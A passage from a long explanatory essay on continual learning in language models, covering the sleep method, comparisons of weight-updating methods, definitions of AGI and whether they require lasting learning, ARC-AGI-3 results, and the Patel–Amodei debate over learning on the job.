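The sleep method gives the model new weights to learn with. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it on 27 October 2026, though a version of the paper by Behrouz and colleagues had been public since September 2025. The method adds offline periods to Hope, during which the model receives no new input. Each period has two stages, which the researchers call memory consolidation and dreaming.

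Consolidation takes place just before a fast block is due to change:

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank set of weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only these added weights, until the model with the updated fast block behaves as the model did before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that the fast block had received in earlier periods.

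The slower block thus takes over what the fast block is about to lose, and its existing weights don't change. The training in step 3 is a form of self-distillation, with the model before the update as the teacher. It also rewards the student for continuing a text as the teacher did.

In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice material and learns from it, much as in SEAL. While the model writes, the software also sends the text through a randomly chosen part of the network that would not normally handle the subject, to encourage unusual combinations of ideas. The software then keeps the texts that seem likely to change the model most and a few random ones.

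Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test of factual questions about passages that the model can no longer see.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with both stages | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement depends on dreaming, the stage that comes largely from SEAL. The full method beats SEAL by only two or three points. The test also doesn't involve a sequence of updates, so it gives little evidence about whether consolidation protects against forgetting as intended.

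The experiment with two languages is a better test of that. The model had to translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, neither of which was in its pretraining data. With in-context learning, it could learn either language alone, but when it learned one after the other, its translations became almost as bad as before it had seen any examples. Hope retained much more, and it improved with each added stage of consolidation. With three stages, it translated both languages nearly as well as when it learned them separately. Fine-tuning and Cartridges each did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages. Behrouz and colleagues show these results only as points on a graph. The result is more impressive than recalling a fact because translation is a demanding skill, but the experiment covered a sequence of only two languages.

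They report several other successes. Models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned to sort customers' requests into categories introduced in stages, more accurately than with elastic weight consolidation. Hope also answered questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens almost perfectly after fine-tuning on that kind of test, but did substantially worse without it. On SEAL's puzzles, sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%, a difference of three attempts out of 40 (eight puzzles with five attempts each).

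A model that slept every night would also need room for the new weights. The researchers suggest reserving these weights in advance and switching them on as needed. A fast block can clear its extra weights after passing what they hold to a slower block, but the slowest block can't do this. Its reserve would presumably run out eventually, and the experiments were too short to show when, or what would happen then.

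### The methods compared

| Method | Largest model tested | Longest sequence of updates | Effect on earlier learning | Use of new knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | Score on other facts down 11% | Answers reworded questions |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | 3 skills | Little loss | 98% on indirect questions, after one training run |
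| SEAL | 7 billion | 8 passages | Earlier passages fade | 47% on questions about a passage |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | About 128 steps, then a reset | Fixed layers hold older knowledge | Predicts text well, loses exact details |
| Titans, small replication | Not stated | 50 passes over new articles | Slow decline with more training | No measurable gain |
| Hope with sleep | 8 billion | 2 languages | First language nearly intact | Translates; 49% on questions about a passage |

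Sparse memory fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that has been tested over as many updates as the town hall would need in a year, and only self-distillation has made new facts almost as usable in the weights as in context. None of these experiments combined many updates with a test of how usable the facts were, for example by running a thousand nightly updates and then asking indirect questions about the first week. The two methods might work together, since sparse fine-tuning controls which weights change and self-distillation controls what the model learns to produce.

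The models are also small. GPT-3, released in 2020, had over twelve times as many weights as the largest model in the table. These methods could work better on larger models, which forget less and are better at acting as their own teachers. But a method that needs four times the resources of fine-tuning, or 750 training runs to judge a set of notes, becomes less practical as the model grows.

These papers mostly compare forgetting under their methods with forgetting under fine-tuning on new material alone, rather than under fine-tuning with replay, which is an important alternative. The closest method to replay that they test is what Shenfeld and colleagues call re-invocation, in which fine-tuning is followed by extra training towards the original model's answers to general questions. Re-invocation recovered part of what the model had lost, but self-distillation did better. It is unknown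 whether sparse fine-tuning or sleep would beat replay with a mixture of new articles and old web pages.

Few researchers have independently checked these methods. Behrouz and colleagues obtained 46.7% with SEAL, close to the 47.0% originally reported. Goyal and colleagues used a smaller model and found the same general pattern as Lin and colleagues. Di Nepi and colleagues could not get the memory in Titans to learn by itself.

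None of the papers reports a released product that uses its method. Online Experiential Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues describe, is designed for models already in use. It extracts general lessons from a model's interactions, distils them into the weights and then repeats the cycle with the updated model. A company could also run self-distillation or SEAL privately and release the result as its next version, which users would see as an ordinary model with fixed weights and a new name.

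## Whether general intelligence requires learning after training

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that general intelligence requires lasting learning from experience. If it doesn't, slow progress on these methods is no reason to think that AGI is far off. The premise is true under some definitions of AGI and false under others. Under still others, it depends on how long a skill takes to learn or what a job involves.

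### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the premise its most direct support. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups together human mental abilities whose test scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. Ten broad abilities from the theory are worth up to 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

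| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. Four of its points are for remembering associations, such as the name of someone the system met yesterday or a format for balance sheets that a user explained earlier in the week. Three are for recalling the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall of things such as an address or a grocery list. The example questions all involve a delay of hours or days. The definition describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions,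 so anyone can grade a system, and two graders may disagree.

A chatbot with saved notes could answer many of these questions. ChatGPT passed most of OpenAI's own tests of factual recall in 2026, so a grader who looked only at the answers would probably give it some of the 10 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues consider such aids "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that a long context window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval makes up for a model's unreliable access to the knowledge in its weights, and hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a low-rank module that keeps adjusting the weights. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also helped write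 the definition, and Hiscott agree that the remedy may be lasting changes to the weights.

One complaint about the workarounds is that they perform badly, which experiments can check. On Continual Learning Bench, for example, systems that kept their history in context improved at several kinds of work, though only modestly. The other complaint is that a workaround is not the same as the ability to learn. A psychologist giving a memory test takes away the notebook because the test is meant to measure memory. Otto would fail that test, but he could still use his notebook to find the museum. Testing a model without its notes is a sensible way to diagnose what it lacks, but it doesn't follow that a system that depends on notes is less than generally intelligent.

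In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models of late 2026 would probably score higher than GPT-5's 57%. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, and newer models have become very good at games that require it.

### Why ten points for memory?

A system with no points for storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and by their definition it would not be an AGI. Premise 4 is therefore true by definition if AGI means a score of 100%. Khoja uses a bar of 95% and gives even odds of reaching it by the end of 2028. The premise is also true by definition at that bar, since a system could clear it only with more than half the points for storage.

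The equal weights are hard to defend in detail. Moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, as much as planning or adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing a system's scores on all ten abilities along with the total. GPT-5's total depends heavily on the weighting. It earned 57 of the 90 points available outside storage, so it would score 63% if storage counted for nothing. If storage counted for 30% and the other abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 44%.

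"A Definition of AGI" also compares the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this would make a system's overall score equal to the lowest of its ten ability scores, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. That can't be right either, because GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4. How much a lack of long-term memory matters depends on the task. An assistant needs that memory to learn the habits of a planning committee, but not to translate a poem.

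Another objection is that the ten abilities come from studies of how people differ, and the same divisions may not suit a machine. A person can keep only a handful of items in working memory, so they have to store much of a 300-page report in long-term memory to use it. A model can keep the whole report in its context window for as long as the task lasts. Some work that needs long-term memory in people therefore needs only working memory in a model.

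The template would also give strange results for people. A blind person would lose most of the points for visual processing, yet nobody doubts that blind people are generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are setting a standard for human-level AI, not a minimum for intelligence, and that humans are the only available example of general intelligence. This reply is fair, but it weakens the sceptical conclusion, because "no AI will soon have the full range of human abilities" is compatible with an AI soon having nine of the ten abilities.

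### Learning a new game as fast as a person

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies this idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that had memorized a million skills but could not learn another would not meet this definition.

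The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 135 small computer games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People finish most games within a few minutes. The foundation included only games that at least two of ten human testers had completed on their first attempt.

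The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number that a middling successful human player took. (A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.) If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI could therefore finish every game and still score only 25%, so a low score does not always mean that it failed to learn.

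When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows scores since then. In the standard setup, a model carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The last column gives scores when the software also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | When reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
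|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The benchmark counts actions but not the money or reasoning used to choose them. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game.

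The two columns in effect test memory, since the weights are the same in both. GPT-6 Astra scores 37 points higher when it can keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI's headline mentions a tripling, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two figures may not be strictly comparable. The sceptic is right that a system without memory learns badly, but in these games the memory does not have to be in the weights.

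Chollet rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, a general-purpose memory is part of the system under test, although some people consider letting a model keep its reasoning an unfair aid.

Updating a model's weights was one way to solve the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the benchmark, but stronger models later solved them without it. In the foundation's 2024 competition, test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle, reached 53.5%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5, whose weights Anthropic does not change after release, had scored 97.5%.

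However, the models may have done some of this learning before release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The foundation has similar suspicions about ARC-AGI-1 and 2, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours without being told it. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games can learn a new one quickly without being as quick to learn other things.

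The games are also short. Chollet's definition covers any skill that a person can acquire, including drafting planning objections, which a clerk may take a year to learn. To learn this skill, a system would have to retain what it learned in January until December, in its weights or elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test this because a player never needs what it learned in one game to play the next. Premise 4 is true under Chollet's definition if "lasting" means lasting as long as the skill takes to learn. The near-perfect scores are good evidence about skills that take twenty minutes to learn, but weak evidence about skills that take a year. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will be about inventing new ideas, so it may not test year-long learning either.

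### Definitions that leave learning out

Other definitions depend only on what a system achieves. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It does not mention memory or learning. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that Astra's game scores do not establish whether the model meets this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Under an economic definition, though, premise 4 depends on whether a system could do most paid work without learning on the job.

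In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which ranks general systems by how they compare with skilled adults. For example, a "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one matches the top tenth. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level. They consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, which supports the sceptic. But they also want AGI to be defined by what a system can do, not how it does it, so learning from notes or from context could count.

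In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models of the time were already general intelligences, despite their flaws, because they could handle many topics, tasks and languages and could learn new tasks from a prompt. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its limits. In 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that current models have human-level general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another.

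At first ENIAC could not store a program, so its operators had to set switches and plug in cables for every new problem. It was still general-purpose, because with the right settings it could do a huge variety of calculations. A model that needs a fresh briefing in every session might be general in the same way. But ENIAC's operators could work out in advance what a given setup would compute, and nobody can do that for a language model with a given briefing. The claim that a model could do almost any intellectual task after a good enough briefing therefore needs to be tested on each kind of task.

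### Learning as a part of intelligence

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) take nearly the opposite view. They regard autonomous learning as a "core capability" and write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*". They attribute the learning that does happen to engineers, who collect the data, choose the training methods and build a new model when the old one is no longer suitable.

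Dupoux and colleagues compare the training of language models with how a toddler learns about a new toy. The child may watch someone else play with it, which is learning from observation, or shake it and see what happens, which is learning from action. They call the mechanisms behind these System A and System B. The child also switches between the two without anyone's help, which they attribute to a controller called System M. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and controls what the child attends to, when the child learns and when old memories are replayed. In a language model, next-token prediction corresponds to System A and reinforcement learning to System B, but developers run them one after the other in a fixed order, in effect doing the job of System M themselves.

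Their practical argument is that any training set will lack some rare cases and that the world keeps changing after the data is collected. More data doesn't solve either problem. This is a good argument that a useful system must adapt after training, but a weaker one that its weights must change. A model that reads about Joan Petrie in its prompt has adapted to the election, and GPT-6 Astra adapted to games it had never seen. The phrase "essentially nothing" is therefore accurate for the weights but too strong for the system as a whole.

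Dupoux and colleagues also start from the central claim and do not try to prove that intelligence is impossible without autonomous learning. They call their design a blueprint that needs much more work. They propose that System M, which controls learning, should be hardwired, as if by evolution, and stay fixed for the system's life, while other parts change and a separate store keeps records of past episodes. This helps the other side, because a defender of language models could describe an assistant with notes in similar terms, with the frozen weights as the fixed part. But Systems A and B would keep building new concepts and habits, whereas notes can only supply text to a model whose concepts stay the same.

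### A person who cannot form new memories

Some people with profound anterograde amnesia reason well although they form almost no new lasting memories. The best-known case is Henry Molaison. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could still hold a conversation, do crosswords and recall his childhood. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. But he soon forgot people he had just met, and he could keep rereading the same magazine as if it were new.

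If Molaison was still generally intelligent, general intelligence does not require the ability to form lasting memories of new facts. He would have fallen short of the strict standard in *A Definition of AGI*, since he would have lost most of the points for storage. That seems a good reason not to require a score of 100% before saying that someone or something has general intelligence.

A sceptic could reply that an intelligence test lasts an hour or two and doesn't require the person to remember anything the next day, so Molaison's score of 112 could not have reflected what he had lost. The sceptic could also point out that Molaison had not stopped learning altogether. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. His brain was still changing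 with practice, so his case does not refute the premise that general intelligence requires some kind of lasting learning.

Neither reply applies to the following imaginary case. Suppose that a woman's brain returns every night to exactly the state it was in on 1 June 2026. In December she still wakes up believing that Harold Pym is mayor of her town. At breakfast she reads that Joan Petrie won the election, understands at once what this means for the new library, and writes to the right person. Each day she reasons, and learns within that day, as well as she did on 1 June. It would be odd to say that she stopped being generally intelligent when the resets began.

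So premise 4 is false in at least one ordinary sense of "intelligent", which refers to what someone can do at a given time with what they already know and what is in front of them. In another sense, intelligence includes growth over a lifetime, and by that standard the woman has lost something essential. English usage doesn't settle which sense a definition of AGI should capture.

Her case does not show that any language model is generally intelligent. Everyone agrees that she was generally intelligent on 1 June and the only question is whether the nightly reset changes that, whereas people dispute whether a model was generally intelligent on the day of its release. Someone could accept everything said about the woman and still think that models reason too unreliably about unfamiliar problems to qualify.

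The comparison fails in other ways too. A model can access a million tokens of context throughout a session, while Molaison lost track of things within minutes. It can also process a long file of notes far faster than he could have read a diary. But he retained skills such as mirror drawing without notes, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

Molaison never lived independently after the operation. He was still intelligent, but his intelligence was not enough for most jobs. If models are generally intelligent only in this sense, premise 4 is false, but the sceptic may still be right that they cannot replace the clerk at the town hall.

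## Whether models can do most human work without learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they improve as they learn on the job. A new town hall clerk, for example, is not much help in her first month. After six months she knows which councillors care about flooding, how the chief planner likes a letter to begin, and which of her own habits cause complaints. If Patel is right, and notes cannot replace such learning, a model with fixed weights could not do most paid work. Premise 4 would then hold even under definitions of AGI that count only economic results.

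### Podcast editing and saxophone lessons

Patel's argument began with his own use of language models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours building tools with them to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These are short tasks that start and end with text, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. The models stayed at that level, while his human editors kept noticing small things about what he and his audience liked and became extremely good.

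Patel writes that a user can help a model only by improving its instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes for the next, who has also never played. He argues that no set of notes would teach a student to play. A model's suggestions did improve after he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He concludes that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even though models could do many white-collar tasks.

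The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel had given up too soon. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. Patel had also complained that Claude Code undid a hard-won optimization because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as programmers do for each other, though he did not know whether this worked yet. He added that employers spend years training people, and that hardly anyone had put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job.

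The saxophone is a poor comparison for office work, because people already teach each other much of it in writing. But Mowshowitz's remedies require someone to notice what the model gets wrong and find the right examples, whereas an employee does most of that without being asked.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel beneath the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that a model could run the training itself, but that companies just did not offer this as an easy feature. He also thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded both as differences of degree.

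Greenblatt also doubted that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle in most useful work. Models in mid-2025 could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and he attributed this to confusion and poor handling of multi-step work. A programmer in the first three hours at a new office doesn't have six months of experience there either, so a lack of such experience is unlikely to explain the gap.

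### Why companies teach skills one by one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) makes a new argument based on how AI companies were spending their money. They were buying practice environments in which models learn, by reinforcement learning, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

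Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have a different small task tomorrow. He argues that nobody will build a training programme for each of these tasks, and that the biologist doesn't need one to do them.

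The macrophage example is more convincing than the dilemma. A town hall might value quick learning and still prefer an applicant who already knows Excel, and teaching Excel to a model once takes less work than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Patel a different reason for the practice environments in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). He said Anthropic was not trying to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalized badly, whereas GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks it had never seen. Amodei expects broad reinforcement learning to have the same effect. If he is right, we can infer little from the spending on Excel lessons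 about whether a model could pick up the biologist's work.

The two also disagree about why companies have been slow to use AI. Patel thinks slow adoption is a sign that models lack ability, since businesses hire strangers all the time and a model could read all of a firm's files in minutes. Amodei answers that even a product as easy to install as Claude Code reaches large companies months after it reaches start-ups, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it. These approvals explain a delay of months better than a delay of many years.

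### Sutskever, Sutton and Karpathy

Three well-known researchers told Patel in late 2025 that language models lacked something important, but they did not all mean the same thing.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He says models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever suspects that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, which would help explain why high scores had brought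 less economic benefit than he expected.

This complaint differs from Patel's, because a model that generalizes badly will do poor work on its first day, before it has had anything to learn from the job. Sutskever agrees that learning after release matters. He points out that if AGI meant someone who can already do everything, a human being would not qualify, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor. After the interview, he added that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

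Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made the broadest objection. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen if it acts, and that a model does not change when something unexpected happens. He also argued, from what he calls the big world hypothesis, that an employee becomes useful by learning about one particular part of the world, including its people and their preferences, and that no training set could contain all of that beforehand.

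The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it requires only that some learning happen after training, and a model that reads the town hall's files is also learning about its particular part of the world. Sutton would have the model store what it learns directly in its weights. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments by Dohare and colleagues mainly showed that this method preserves a network's ability to learn, rather than what it has already learned.

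Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that nobody would yet hire an AI agent as an intern. He said this was partly because agents lack continual learning, and also because they aren't intelligent enough and use computers poorly. He thinks people distil the day's events into their brains during sleep, and that models have no equivalent.

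His best example, though, involves a different fault. Karpathy had just written nanochat, a small, complete program for building a chatbot, in about 8,000 lines of code. Coding models were little help. They kept trying to replace his own routine for synchronizing eight chips with the component most programmers use. His routine was already in the code, so a memory of last week's work would not have helped the models see it. Karpathy blamed strong habits the models had learned from the internet and thought they might do better if they had memorized less.

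### How much data a skill takes

In June 2026 Patel traced the problem to poor sample efficiency. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. A leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion, it trains on 500,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood.

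One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the connections of a trained brain, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a good way of learning, but people have to do most of their learning within their lifetimes.

Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has more connections than any model has weights. Patel answers this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, which predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

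loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size (N) and data (D), the N term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the D term. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so the D term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without increasing the loss. The developer could then reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Both figures are far smaller than 500,000, so making today's kind of model bigger would not close the gap, though a new design might follow a different formula.

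It is less clear that the gap matters for work. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so the model can be very profitable even if it had to read every public program on the internet before writing a decent one. A person who needed to read that much would never start a career. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. If models learned as efficiently as the best people do, with a similar amount of computation, they would quickly become far better than any person. Most jobs therefore probably require much less sample efficiency than humans have.

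Patel answers that data cannot always be bought. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls a skill "grindable" if a model can practise it repeatedly in copies of the same situation. Programming is grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and reward those that add it. Reinforcement learning needs this many attempts because a model learns so little from each one. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information about whether it succeeded.

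Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or a new business a thousand times with one detail changed. Dunmarsh council decides each planning application once, perhaps months after an objection arrives, and the next application concerns a different piece of land. A clerk learns something from each decision, but a model that needed a thousand attempts to learn each lesson would learn very little in the length of a clerk's career.

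The same shortage of data affects learning after release. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does update a model from use, on more than 400 million requests a day. But all those requests teach the model the same thing, which is what suggested edits programmers accept. A clerk's week of work produces far less data. In-context learning works far better with small amounts of data, perhaps because the model stores much more information per token from its context than from its training data. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores 35 million times as much.

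Simulation could help models learn more from limited experience. Patel mentions EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. A model could likewise practise presenting planning objections to simulated councillors, but it would learn the wrong lessons if they didn't behave like the real ones.

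### Reading in instead of learning

Amodei's main reply to Patel is that models may not need to learn on the job. He argues that pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model far broader knowledge than any employee has, and that the model can learn the rest in context. He describes in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-lived than the learning people do at work. He was not sure, but he told Patel that this broad knowledge and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

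Asked about video editing, Amodei said that such a system would watch the old interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of past edits and question the staff. Anthropic's own engineers already worked somewhat like this with Claude Code. Some no longer wrote code themselves, and he rarely heard the complaint that Claude had not been at the company for a year.

Patel objected that programming is unusual, because the code is a written memory of everything the team has done. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since if reading the code gives a model what a new engineer needs six months to absorb, the model doesn't need those six months. They are both right about code, but they disagree about how many other jobs leave such a complete record. The minutes of Dunmarsh council show that a barn conversion was refused, but probably not that the chairman had already made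 up his mind when he saw the car park.

In June 2026, Patel considered whether a context window large enough to hold six months of work could replace learning on the job. He rejected the idea because the memory needed grows with everything the model reads, and because he thinks people do well at their jobs by compressing experience into general lessons and forgetting most of the details. Evidence on long contexts partly supports him, since models find a passage in a long text much more reliably than they reason over the whole text.

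### What models with fixed weights did in 2026

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Eighteen months earlier, by Greenblatt's account, they could not match a programmer given three hours. Each model's weights stayed fixed after release, so the improvement came from better training before release and better use of context. This is good evidence that Greenblatt was right about programming and that the inability to learn after release was not what held models back in that field in 2025.

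AI-written code is weaker evidence, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. In February Amodei said that models were already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he called this a weak test and estimated that coding models made the company's work only 15 to 20% faster overall. In October Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work. Deciding what to build and what to reject may be the part of the job that takes experience of the company, which would fit Patel's theory well. A company might also keep people in that role because it wants someone responsible for the result.

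In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Patel had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve the remaining problems of AI. The proof removes one reason for doubt, since a lack of lasting learning evidently does not prevent discoveries that generations of experts had missed, but it doesn't show that automated researchers will solve those problems. Mathematics is also the easiest case for a model with fixed weights. It has three advantages that the clerk's job lacks: almost everything a mathematician needs to know about a famous problem is in print, intermediate results can be saved in a file, and a proof can be checked.

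Experimental research is closer to ordinary work, because the researcher has to find out things that are not written down anywhere. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight unpublished problems typical of AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used that result to design the next experiment. The coding agent was the same for every model, so a model could not score well just by programming better. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing counts as twice as good.

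Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. This is a kind of sample efficiency, measured within a session. Patel's factor of 500,000 describes how models learn in training and seems to be little guide to how they learn from results they see during a session. Opus may have needed less computing partly because it knew more to begin with, but that is Amodei's point about broad training. The test leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

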